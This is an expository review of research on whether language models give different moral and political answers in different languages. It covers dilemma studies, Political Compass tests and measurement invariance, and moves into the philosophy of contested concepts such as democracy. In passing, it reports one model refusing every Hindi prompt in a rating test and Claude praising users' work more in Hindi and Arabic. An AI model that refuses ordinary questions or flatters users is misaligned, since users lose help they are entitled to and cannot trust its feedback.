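Some of this variation would probably appear without any change of language. When Jin and colleagues reworded the dilemmas in five ways for two Llama models, at least four of the five versions produced the same choice in 75.9% of cases. In the rest, the answers split three to two. The models in the study are also old by now, and a forced choice between two deaths is unlike what most people ask a chatbot.

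The researchers also measured how far a model's preferences were from those of people, using the distance

MIS = ‖p_h − p_m‖

where p_h and p_m are the six preferences of the humans and the model, written as fractions. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to √6, or about 2.45. For most models, this distance had no significant relationship with how many people speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.38 in Chinese and 0.68 in Spanish, but 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

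*One Model, Many Morals* seems to contradict this because it reports a large advantage for English. It tested 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters in English, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Hindi. For one of its four datasets, native speakers of each language judged which of two actions was right. The models matched the speakers' majority judgments best in English, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.75. They scored 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

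The number of speakers may be a poor guide to how well a model handles a language. Arabic and Hindi are among the most widely spoken languages, but models have far less training text in either than in English. A comparison by number of speakers could therefore miss a penalty for languages with little training text.

The low scores may also have little to do with morals. On a two-way choice where both answers are equally common, a model that always picks the same option gets a weighted F1 score of 0.33, almost exactly the score for Hindi. Answers in the wrong format may have lowered the Hindi score further. In the Qwen3.5 family, the largest model scored much higher in Arabic and Hindi than the smallest, which suggests that the small models struggled with the task. But the largest Gemma 4 model did worse in both languages than some of the smaller ones.

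Even in English and Spanish, which models handle well, the judgments disagreed on roughly 9% to 20% of items, depending on the dataset. One item asked whether it was reasonable to stop exercising with a trainer who was taking a break because of overwork. The model accepted the excuse in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish but rejected it in Arabic, on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train effectively. It seems to have misread the situation rather than applied a different moral principle.

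The study concludes that models reason similarly across languages but reach different judgments. In five of the six languages, Qwen3.5-27B's explanations most often used utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their effects on overall well-being. In Hindi, they most often used reasoning about duties and rules.

This contrast between judgments and reasoning is weaker than it looks. The judgments came from 13 models, but the explanations came from only one, the model with the best average score. Some prompts also told the model which moral theory to apply. The Hindi prompt for one set of questions, for instance, cast the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics. Giving the same instruction in every language makes similar reasoning more likely. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified the explanations, and a human expert checked 40 of them, all in English or Hindi.

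### Do the answers follow the speakers' values?

If a model learns moral views from what each community writes, its answers should differ between languages in roughly the way the communities differ, but there is little evidence that they do.

Switzerland's French-speaking and German-speaking regions often vote differently on subjects such as welfare and European integration, so Swiss votes can be used to test whether models' answers in the two languages differ in the same way. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found no statistically significant correlation between the gap in the models' French and German answers and the gap between the regions (−0.23). However, with 48 votes, the test had only about a 55% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

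*Clash of Languages* compared its neutral points with World Values Survey results on 11 topics and found no significant relationship on any of them. It also grouped the languages by similarity and compared the groups with the civilisations proposed by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, such as Western, Islamic and Orthodox. The match was no better than chance. The most similar pair of languages was Spanish and Russian, followed by German and Portuguese. Both tests used only 16 languages, so they could easily have missed a moderate link.

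Vicario and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They asked GPT-4o-mini how justifiable 13 actions are, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), using the wording of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The model answered each question ten times in each language. The researchers then combined its answers into a score for each country, weighted by the languages in which people there had taken the survey. How well the model reflected differences between countries depended on the subject:

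- **Cheating the public:** The model condemned tax evasion, bribery, fare-dodging and false benefit claims almost completely in every language. People were more lenient, and differed more from country to country.
- **Sexuality, family and euthanasia:** On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, casual sex and euthanasia, the model's scores varied much less between countries than people's did, and stayed close to those of Western countries. The study contradicts itself on whether the model was stricter or more lenient than people elsewhere, so the narrower range is the safer finding.
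- **Political violence:** People in nearly all countries reject it, but the model's scores varied more between countries than theirs did. For many countries the model put it near the middle of the scale.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, the small test in which models scored topics from 0 to 100, included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Prompts in Arabic lowered scores for sex and abortion and generally raised those for Islam, Christianity and religion as a whole, roughly as surveys of Arabic-speaking countries would suggest. But both models gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese, which is harder to explain by local opinion.

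In the same test, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave nearly every topic a score between 60 and 70, and refused all 20 times it was asked in Hindi. Its scores changed little between the other languages, but they also changed little between topics, so they are almost no evidence of what it favours.

### Tone and emphasis in real conversations

All these studies used questions written by researchers. Anthropic instead analysed 309,815 conversations in which users asked Claude for something subjective, such as advice or feedback. The sample covered Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations per model in each language.

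A Claude model read each conversation and marked which of 339 values Claude had expressed, such as encouragement, accuracy or harm reduction. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed, and the analysis controlled for all three. Anthropic then looked for values that tended to occur together and reduced them to four axes:

| Axis | Languages in which Claude leaned furthest each way |
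|---|---|
| Warmth or rigour | Warmth in Hindi and Arabic, rigour in English and Russian |
| Candour or execution | Candour in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |
| Deference or caution | Deference in Arabic, caution in English |
| Depth or brevity | Depth in English, brevity in Arabic |

Claude varied most between languages on the first two axes. In Hindi and Arabic, it was more polite and playful and more often praised the user's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions and corrected details. In Dutch, it more readily admitted its mistakes.

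The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in expressed values that remained after the controls, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Most of the differences between similar conversations therefore lie outside the axes. The two ends of an axis are also not always opposites, since the same conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candour and execution.

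The labelling is another weak point. The Decoder reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, assigned the labels. If Sonnet labels ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, Claude will seem warmer in Hindi even when it gives the same advice. Anthropic checked for this by reviewing labels by hand and by testing 800 conversations translated into eight languages, which should receive the same labels as the originals. These checks did not rule out a remaining bias, and the translation test covered only eight of the study's 20 languages.

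The controls also cannot make the conversations identical. Two requests for feedback on a business plan may match in task and topic even though one plan is much better. Anthropic suggests that people who submit the same plan in Hindi and in Russian could get different impressions of its quality. The study does not show whether Claude would reach a different verdict. Claude might list the same three problems in both languages but open with praise in Hindi and with the most serious problem in Russian.

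### Why the results seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Suppose a model's support for a policy is 15 points lower in Hindi than in English, on a scale from 0 to 100, and its answers within each language vary with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that it votes Yes whenever its support is above 50. How often its votes match then depends on where it started:

| Average support in English | Average support in Hindi | Yes votes in English | Yes votes in Hindi | Matching votes |
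|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65 | almost 100% | 93% | 93% |
| 55 | 40 | 69% | 16% | 37% |

A rating scale would show the same 15-point gap whether the model leans strongly to one side or is close to undecided. A vote nearly hides the gap in the first case and exaggerates it in the second.

This may help to explain the results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were the most consistent models in the Swiss test. In the test with scores from 0 to 100, they varied more between languages than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and Sonnet 4.6. Their average standard deviations were 6.0 and 6.9 points, compared with 4.2 for both smaller models, but the difference was not statistically significant. A shift of six or seven points would rarely change a vote unless the model was almost undecided. The two tests also covered different subjects, and the models may have been more consistent in the Swiss test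 partly because they had memorized the results.

Democracy was among the most stable topics in the 0-to-100 test, yet it showed the largest effect of language in *Clash of Languages*. In the first test, models rated how good democracy is for society. The second compared their neutral articles about democracy with arguments for and against it. A model could rate democracy equally highly in two languages but spend more of the article on corruption and deadlock in one of them.

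The studies also covered different languages and models. Three of the four Swiss languages are closely related, and all four communities share a political system. *Clash of Languages* included languages as different as Thai, Swahili and Greek, and many of its models were small, fast versions such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. *One Model, Many Morals* used open models, some very small. Its results are better evidence of what happens when a model handles a language poorly than of how the strongest models behave.

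### What changes most and least

Across these studies, language most clearly affects how warm a model sounds, how much it questions the user, and which considerations it stresses. It also affects the model's answers on particular topics, notably sexuality and religion, and its choices when it has no strong preference.

A model's verdicts change least across languages when it leans heavily to one side. GPT-4o-mini condemned bribery and tax evasion in every language, and the newer models' ratings of gender equality and free speech were fairly steady. Piper's test found similarly consistent advice to a woman whose husband had hit her. On most of these questions, many people, or at least many of the training texts, take the same side.

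A model can lean consistently towards one side even if its neutral point shifts. In *Clash of Languages*, the judge model rated the help given to the two sides of an issue as unequal in 14.5% of pairs, most often on gender, immigration and climate change. The unequal help favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side, and all 11 models leaned that way. In every language, the models hedged more when they argued against the position. The share of pairs rated unequal depends on the judge. On a smaller set of pairs, one judge rated 85.9% as equal and another 97.2%.

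A model's answers can be inconsistent across languages even on a topic where people widely agree, such as political violence. Vicario and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's scores depended on how it interpreted the term. "Political violence" can mean anything from throwing stones at a protest to assassination, and its closest translation may imply a milder act in one language than in another.

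## Does a translated questionnaire ask the same question?

If "political violence" sounds milder in one language, a model can rate it as more justifiable there without being more tolerant of violence. International surveys face the same problem. Their researchers check for measurement invariance, the condition that a questionnaire measures the same thing on the same scale in every language or group. They usually describe an answer with the equation

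x = τ + λξ + ε

Here x is the score on a question, and ξ is the attitude behind it, which nobody can observe directly. The loading λ is the number of points the score rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the average score when ξ is 0, and ε is random error. Invariance has three levels, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What must match across languages | What researchers can then compare |
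|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go with which attitudes | The structure of the questionnaire |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings λ | Correlations, and gaps between respondents |
| Scalar | The structure, the loadings λ and the intercepts τ | Average scores |

If a questionnaire fails at the first level, it may be measuring different things in different languages, for instance because "democracy" has different meanings. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that researchers cannot compare the scores at all in that case.

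### Same attitude, different score

Suppose a question asks how strongly a model supports an inheritance tax, on a scale from 1 to 10. The loading is 0.5 in both English and Hindi, but the intercept is 2 in English and 3 in Hindi. Leaving out random error, the scores are:

| | Attitude ξ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 |
| Hindi, same attitude | 6 | 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 |
| Hindi, weaker support | 4 | 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 |

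The model's scores differ by a point if its attitude is the same in both languages, and they can match if it supports the tax less in Hindi. Unequal loadings instead distort the gaps between models. With a loading of 0.5 in English and 0.25 in Hindi, two models whose attitudes differ by 4 units would be 2 points apart in English but 1 point apart in Hindi.

Real results are often ambiguous in this way. In *AIPsychoBench* (2025), models scored higher on extraversion in Russian than in English, by an average of 8.2% of the maximum score. The models may present themselves as more outgoing in Russian, or the Russian statements may be easier to agree with. *The cross-cultural validity of the Resilience Scale for Adults*, which compares Norway and Brazil, notes that intercepts can be unequal because people in one culture are more inclined to agree with statements.

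The wording of the answer options also affects how models respond. In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), models consistently preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important", and tended to avoid "rather important" regardless of its meaning. A translator choosing between near-synonyms could therefore raise or lower every score without noticing.

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) reports that models rated political figures most positively on average in Arabic and Chinese, and least positively in Russian. The researchers did not assume a common scale, and for some comparisons they ignored the average difference between groups. This removes a difference in intercepts, but it would also remove a real tendency to view political figures more favorably when answering in Arabic.

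### Testing for invariance

Survey researchers test for invariance with confirmatory factor analysis. They fit the equation to answers in both languages, first letting the loadings and intercepts differ, then forcing the loadings to be equal, and then forcing the intercepts to be equal too. If the fit gets much worse at one of these steps, the questionnaire is not invariant at that level. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) applied this test to the English and Chinese versions of a questionnaire about how empathetic people find technology. On a measure where 1 is a perfect fit, the score fell only from 0.974 to 0.971 and then to 0.964, so average scores in the two languages were reasonably comparable.

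The test needs many respondents with different attitudes, so researchers would need many different models. Asking one model the same question a thousand times mostly measures the randomness in its output. The models' answers would also have to follow the structure of the questionnaire, and often they do not. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites a study of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. People who agree with a statement tend to disagree with its opposite, so their scores on oppositely worded statements had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. For the models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, because models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too.

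Such habits can make a model look like an ordinary person. A model that gives the same answer to every question scores near the middle of the scale on a balanced questionnaire, as many people do. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop giving AI systems human tests and develop new tests for AI systems.

### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can also measure how people use a scale by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary people from short descriptions. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) call these descriptions anchoring vignettes and test them on political efficacy, the influence people feel they have over their government.

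Researchers asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in an election that observers considered free and fair, and nothing comparable had happened in China. Yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican ones.

Each respondent also rated five imaginary people who lack clean drinking water, on the same scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to address the problem and is likely to win. Moses cannot vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. His situation is the same whoever rates it, so differences in the ratings reveal differences in how people use the scale.

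Suppose a Mexican respondent gives herself 2 out of 5 and Moses 1, while a Chinese respondent gives himself 3 and Moses 4. The Chinese respondent's own score is higher, but only the Mexican respondent claims more say than Moses. In the survey, 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below Moses. Chinese respondents scored 0.67 standard deviations higher than Mexican respondents of the same age, sex and education before the correction, but 0.36 standard deviations lower after it.

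King and colleagues checked the vignette method against an objective measure, an eye chart. People in China and Slovakia rated their own vision about equally, but the chart showed that the Chinese respondents saw less well. Correcting the ratings with vignettes revealed the same difference.

The correction assumes that respondents use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the vignettes, and that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way. The second assumption can fail across cultures. The researchers considered describing a healthy person as someone who can run 20 kilometres, but some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought wanting to run that far was odd or even a sign of mental illness, so they judged the runner less healthy.

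A version for language models could describe imaginary people with different views on an inheritance tax, from one who wants to abolish it to one who wants to double it. The model would rate each person's support for the tax, and its own, in every language. If it rated every imaginary person one point higher in Hindi, a one-point rise in its own score would not indicate a different attitude.

Such a test would need several vignettes close to the model's own position, because distant vignettes reveal little about that part of the scale. It would also need independent translations and a check that the model ranks the imaginary people in the same order in every language. Each rating should come from a separate conversation. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* found that people answered less consistently when a single question asked them to compare themselves directly with a vignette.

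The first assumption may be the hardest to meet. Developers often train models not to take sides, so a model might give itself a neutral 5 in every language but rate the imaginary people freely. Its ratings of them would then not help researchers interpret its own score.

For questions about other people's values, researchers can keep the language fixed instead. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested models with questions about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Within one language, any effect of that language on the response scale applies to all four countries, so it cannot explain differences between the models' answers about them.

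### Five models on the Political Compass

The Political Compass is an online questionnaire with an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) gave the questionnaire's 62 statements to five models in English, Spanish and French, using the official translations. Each statement went to the model separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. The model chose one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The paper ran the questionnaire four times in each language, with some randomness in the output, to measure how much the scores varied by chance.

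All five models were on the economic left in every language, and 14 of the 15 positions were libertarian. But the order of the models changed. On the economic axis, where lower scores are further left, the results were:

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
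| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

Of the ten pairs of the five models, four switched order on the economic axis between English and Spanish, and four between English and French. On the social axis, four switched in Spanish and five in French. Two unrelated rankings would differ on five pairs on average, so the English ranking barely predicted the Spanish and French rankings.

These counts can make the change look more widespread than it was. All four economic reversals in Spanish involve Mistral, which went from the least left-wing model to the most. The other four models kept their order. The English scores spanned only 1.41 points, so Mistral's shift of 1.72 points took it past every other model. Chance is unlikely to explain that shift, which was about seven times its standard deviation across the four runs.

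To see whether the official translations were responsible, the researchers retranslated the questionnaire into Spanish and French with DeepL, a translation program. The new Spanish version differed from the official one in the wording of 55 of the 62 statements. In the original test, 13 of the 30 shifts between languages had kept their direction when the researchers varied the mix of statements. Twelve of those 13 did so again with the new translations. However, both tests used the same English answers, so any peculiarity of the English wording would have affected both.

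The researchers then reworded all three versions by having DeepL translate them into German and back. GPT-3.5 was still further right in French than in English, but by 2.6 points instead of 4.8. Its 2.1-point shift to the right in Spanish disappeared, and the other four models all had robust shifts to the left in Spanish, which only Mistral had before the rewording.

Changing the questionnaire altered the pattern again. On the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, GPT-5.2, Qwen and Mistral all shifted left in Spanish, and GPT-3.5 did not shift right.

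Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore do not conclude that a model has a different ideology in each language. If GPT-3.5 were more right-wing in Spanish, the shift should have persisted both when the questions were paraphrased and when the questionnaire was changed. The design also cannot fully separate the effect of a language from that of the particular wording used. Mistral is the best candidate for a real difference, because its economic score was further left in Spanish in every version and on both questionnaires, but even this shift was not robust with the DeepL translation.

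### Eleven models in English and Russian

Didenko and colleagues found a much more stable order. Their test, GYROval, has 224 scenarios in which a model chooses between two reasonable courses of action. It scores models on two axes, one from sacred to secular values and the other from obedience to "emancipative" values such as autonomy and equality. A model's score on each axis is the share of its answers that favour the secular or emancipative option. Eleven models answered in both English and Russian.

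Switching to Russian moved the scores by an average of 0.029 on the emancipative axis and 0.036 on the secular axis, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall rankings in the two languages had a Spearman correlation of 0.82. The English and Spanish economic rankings in the Political Compass test had a Spearman correlation of 0.

A stable ranking of models does not establish measurement invariance. Ten of the eleven models moved towards the emancipative option in Russian, although no single model's shift was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A translation that makes this option slightly more attractive would raise every model's score and leave the ranking intact. Didenko and colleagues therefore say their results support stable rankings but not measurement invariance. They found much larger shifts when they changed the model's role. Across the 20 models they tested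 in English, the average score was 0.80 when a model judged someone else's behaviour and 0.57 when it acted as an agent.

Survey researchers disagree about how much invariance a comparison needs. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, treat it as a condition for comparing averages meaningfully. Christian Welzel, who created the index of emancipative values behind one of GYROval's axes, considers the strict requirement excessive. His index is not invariant across countries among human respondents. How much invariance is needed depends partly on the claim. If models keep the same order in both languages, that can support the claim that one model is more secular than another in both. Whether a single model favours the same things in both languages has to be judged from its scores rather than from the order of the models.

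### Why one order held and the other did not

Changing the language reverses the order of two models only if the difference between their score shifts is larger than the original gap between their scores. The 20 models in GYROval ranged from 0.55 to 0.84, so a typical language shift was about a tenth of the range. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, the average shift between English and Spanish was 0.80 points, more than half the English range. The number of reversals therefore depends partly on how close the models' scores were to begin with. This may not be the whole explanation, because the eleven models that also answered in Russian were closer together than the full group.

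The type of question may matter too. GYROval uses concrete situations and has no "agree" or "strongly agree" to translate. An earlier study by the same group used short attitude questions, and changing the language often affected the answers more than changing the model did. Didenko and colleagues mainly credit the scenarios for the smaller effect of language in GYROval, but the two studies also used different models and measured different values. Giving the same models both kinds of question in the same languages would be a better test.

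GYROval's ranking of models may also look more stable than it is. The two options always appeared in the same order, and the secular or emancipative option came second in 91.5% of the scenarios where an automatic check could identify it. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore rank high in both languages, whatever its values. A pilot test found no substantial effect of option order, but the records don't include its sample size or results.

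### Making a comparison interpretable

A second, independent translation shows whether a shift depends on one translator's choices. The original needs a second version as well, because every other language is compared with it. On a reworded English version of the Political Compass test, four of the models scored 0.9 to 2.5 points further to the right, a larger difference than the average shift between English and Spanish. These answers came from a separate session, so wording may not be the only cause.

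Paraphrasing a question within one language shows how much wording alone changes the answers, which gives a baseline for the effect of changing languages. Suppose three English wordings of a question give scores of 40, 50 and 60, and three Hindi wordings give 46, 56 and 66. The Hindi average is 6 points higher, but a researcher with only one wording in each language could find anything from a 14-point drop to a 26-point rise. *Measuring the Machine* used 6 to 20 paraphrases of each survey question. Free writing needs a similar baseline, since differences between prompts within one language accounted for most of the variation in *Clash of Languages*.

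Researchers should also compare answers statement by statement, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall score. Qwen's economic score on the Political Compass was the same in English and Spanish to three decimal places, even though its answers to individual statements differed. This comparison also shows whether a shift comes from only a few statements. Across the five models, five statements accounted for 57% of the total movement on the economic axis between English and Spanish.

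A few mistranslated statements could therefore produce much of an apparent difference in ideology. To check, Levy Yeyati and colleagues reviewed all 62 Spanish statements before looking at any answers, and marked ten whose meaning had changed. Excluding those ten did not reverse any of the robust shifts between English and Spanish.

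## Can two answers share concepts but not an ideology?

Even if a question were translated perfectly, so that it was about fairness in both languages, matching answers might not express the same politics. Two people can agree that a tax is unfair when one thinks the poor pay too much and the other thinks the rich do. They probably have the same concept of fairness, but they want opposite changes to the tax.

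### Concept and conception

The philosopher John Rawls, building on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguished the concept of justice from conceptions of it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People with different views of justice can share the concept, which is that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and strike a proper balance between competing claims to the benefits of social life. The concept doesn't specify which distinctions are arbitrary or which balance is proper. A conception of justice is a set of principles for settling those questions, and libertarians and socialists settle them differently.

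Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, tried to explain why such disputes can go on forever without resting on confusion. He imagined a game like skittles, but with no points or judges. One team relies on speed, another on aim, another on spin. All the supporters agree that "the champions" are whoever plays the game best, but each group thinks its own team does, because each weighs speed, aim and spin differently.

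A concept is essentially contested, in Gallie's sense, if it meets five conditions. People use it to credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, people can reasonably rank those parts differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as the achievement. Finally, each side knows that others dispute its use of the word.

A sceptic could reply that the teams are playing different games under one name. Gallie therefore added two more conditions. All sides must trace their use of the word to the same example, such as a famous team of the past, whose authority they all accept, and their rivalry must plausibly help sustain what that example achieved.

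Democracy was one of Gallie's own cases. It can mean mainly that a majority can choose and remove governments, that all citizens have an equal chance of reaching political office, or that citizens take an active part in politics at every level. All sides look back to the same example, a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality that includes the French Revolution. A model could stress elections in English and participation in Chinese while praising democracy equally in both.

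### Disagreement needs common ground

Two people can agree or disagree only if they are talking about the same thing. If an American and a Briton both say that football is too dangerous for children, they have not agreed, because they mean different games. They also have not disagreed if one says it is dangerous and the other says it is safe.

Donald Davidson made a general argument of this kind in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl. Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have misjudged the mast's position, or may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. To work out which, a listener has to assume that the friend is right about most other things, such as that a boat is passing and has two masts. Without that assumption, the listener could not tell what any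 of the friend's words mean, and so could not identify a mistake. Davidson concluded that differences of opinion make sense only against a large background of shared belief.

Davidson also held that no evidence can settle whether two speakers differ in what they believe or in what they mean. This makes it hard to separate concepts from stances. Suppose a model calls a one-party state a democracy in Chinese but denies it in English. The model may have one concept of democracy and contradict itself about this state, or the Chinese and English words may mean different things in its answers.

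More questions would help, even if they never settle the matter completely. If the answers in both languages agree about Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, rigged elections and votes for women, the simplest interpretation is that they share a concept and disagree about one case. If they disagree on nearly everything, a difference in meaning is more likely.

Two speakers may be able to use a moral word more differently than they could most words and still mean the same thing by it. In a series of papers from the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described a planet called Moral Twin Earth, adapting a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Putnam had imagined a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Many philosophers accept that the inhabitants' word "water" would mean something different from ours.

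In Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth thought experiment, people on another planet use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to decide what to do and to praise or blame each other. But suppose that our use of these words ultimately tracks which actions have the best consequences, while theirs tracks which actions respect certain duties. Horgan and Timmons find it more natural to say that the two peoples disagree about what is wrong than that they mean different things by the word. The two peoples share the concept because the word has the same role in guiding and judging action. If "wrong" worked like "water", they would mean different things by it and have nothing to argue about.

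Janice Dowell objected in 2016 that English speakers have no special insight into what words mean in an imaginary language, so their intuitions about the case are poor evidence. The objection is weaker for real languages, since bilingual speakers know both languages.

If Horgan and Timmons are right, a model could judge actions by their consequences in English and by duties in Hindi and still have one concept of wrongness. *One Model, Many Morals* reported roughly this contrast in one model's explanations, though on weak evidence. Such answers would express rival moral views, so evidence of a shared concept does not, on its own, make it likely that a model's answers agree, though it does mean that answers that differ really conflict.

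### Words that take sides

Some words make it harder to separate the concept from the stance. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called concepts such as courage, treachery and brutality "thick" because they describe and evaluate at once. To call someone courageous is to say that the person faced danger for a purpose, and usually also to praise them. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, evaluate but describe little. Purity is a thick concept that many people reject altogether, at least when the subject is sex.

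Philosophers disagree about whether what a word describes can be separated from the praise or blame it carries. R. M. Hare thought that a neutral word could, in principle, pick out exactly the same acts as "courageous" without praising them. John McDowell doubted this. He thought that someone who could not see why a community admires courage might learn a list of examples but would not know how to extend it to new cases, such as a burglar who climbs an icy roof. More recently, Pekka Väyrynen has argued that the praise or blame is usually something speakers convey by using the word, and not part of its meaning.

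If Hare is right, a model could apply "impure" exactly as a devout community does without leaning towards that community's morality. On McDowell's view, the model would first have to grasp the community's outlook, but it could do so without endorsing it. Williams pointed out that an anthropologist can learn to use a community's thick words correctly without adopting them. Two answers can therefore share even a thick concept and still reflect different ideologies.

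An answer in thick vocabulary can be ambiguous. If a model denies that sex before marriage is impure, the answer could mean that the act is innocent or that purity is the wrong standard. Agreement can also be uninformative. Vicario and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini condemned bribery in every language, but a payment hardly counts as a bribe unless it is improper. Two communities could both condemn bribery and still disagree about whether a businessman may give an official a gift after receiving a permit. Describing the gift and asking whether it was wrong would better test whether the model makes the same judgment in both languages.

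A word and its translation can also differ in how much approval they express. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, give the example of "impressed", which is clearly positive in English, while its Italian counterpart "impressionato" is more negative. The Chinese word *xuanchuan* can translate both "publicity" and "propaganda", and often lacks the disapproval of the English "propaganda". A model asked about government *xuanchuan* might sound more tolerant in Chinese only because the question was milder.

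### What people mean by democracy

Hardly any government now rejects the word "democracy". More than 90% of the world's constitutions assert democratic rule, according to a figure cited in *Overselling democracy claiming legitimacy* (Brunkert, 2022). China's constitution calls the country a "people's democratic dictatorship", and the Chinese Communist Party's official list of twelve "core socialist values" includes democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law. If a model endorses those four values in Chinese and in English, both the party and its liberal critics could accept its answers.

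Ordinary people also differ in what they mean by "democracy". *Democracy Misunderstood* (Welzel and Kirsch, 2017) analysed answers from about 75,000 people in 60 countries, collected for the World Values Survey between 2010 and 2014. Respondents rated how essential various things are to democracy, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (definitely). The question's introduction stated that many things are desirable but not essential to democracy.

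| Proposed characteristic of democracy | Rated 8 to 10 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People choose their leaders in free elections | 67% | 3% |
| Women have the same rights as men | 65% | 4% |
| Civil rights protect people from state oppression | 56% | 4% |
| People obey their rulers | 37% | 12% |
| The army takes over when government is incompetent | 21% | 28% |
| Religious authorities ultimately interpret the laws | 18% | 28% |

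Welzel and Kirsch call the first three notions liberal and the last three authoritarian. Many people accept both kinds. When Welzel and Kirsch averaged each set and converted it to a scale from 0 to 1, more than 20% of respondents scored above 0.60 on both. People who favoured the liberal notions tended to reject the authoritarian ones in Japan (a correlation of −0.41) but accept them in India (+0.45).

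Asking people whether they support democracy reveals little about these differences. Among respondents who embraced the authoritarian notions, 54% said they preferred democratic to authoritarian rule, compared with 63% of those who rejected them. Kruse, Ravlik and Welzel (2017) argue that where people expect little of democracy, widespread support for it can even indicate that they accept authoritarian rule as legitimate.

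Some of the overlap may come from respondents who give high ratings to everything. If this habit is more common in India than in Japan, it could also explain part of the difference between the correlations. Other respondents may have taken "essential to democracy" to mean "good", despite the warning.

It is harder to say whether the authoritarian notions are a rival conception of democracy or a mistake about the concept. Welzel and Kirsch call them misunderstandings. The abstract of the published version of *Democracy Misunderstood* (2018) describes them more mildly, as mixing with liberal notions and sometimes overshadowing them. Gallie was more permissive still. He thought it confused to treat the power to remove governments as an absolute requirement of democracy, since a government might respond to public opinion without competitive elections. But even on Gallie's account, a tradition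 of revolts against inequality gives little support to the idea that democracy means obeying rulers. People who hold that view may be using "democracy" as a name for good government.

Public opinion researchers have already faced this problem. In *Under the Veil of Democracy*, Chapman warns that assuming everyone has the same idea of democracy can bias studies of how public opinion affects democratic decline.

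The same goes for language models. In the test with scores from 0 to 100, ratings of democracy stayed comparatively stable across four languages, but the conception of democracy could still differ between them. Researchers could check this by asking models to rate the survey's list of characteristics in every language. Suppose a model rated democracy 9 out of 10 in two languages, but rated free elections 10 and obedience 2 in one language, and 8 and 7 in the other. If the translated scales were comparable, the matching 9s would hide a large political difference.

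### What word associations can and cannot reveal

Another way to look for differences in meaning is to compare the company that words keep. Thompson and colleagues did this for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes for each word from the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers trained the embeddings on each language's Wikipedia and compared two languages at a time:

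1. They took a word in one language and found its closest neighbours. For "beautiful", these included "colourful" (a similarity of 0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51).
2. They looked up how close the translations of those neighbours were to the translated word. In French, the matching similarities to *beau* were only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20.
3. They calculated the correlation between the two sets of similarities.
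4. They repeated the procedure in the opposite direction and averaged the two correlations. The result is the word's alignment.

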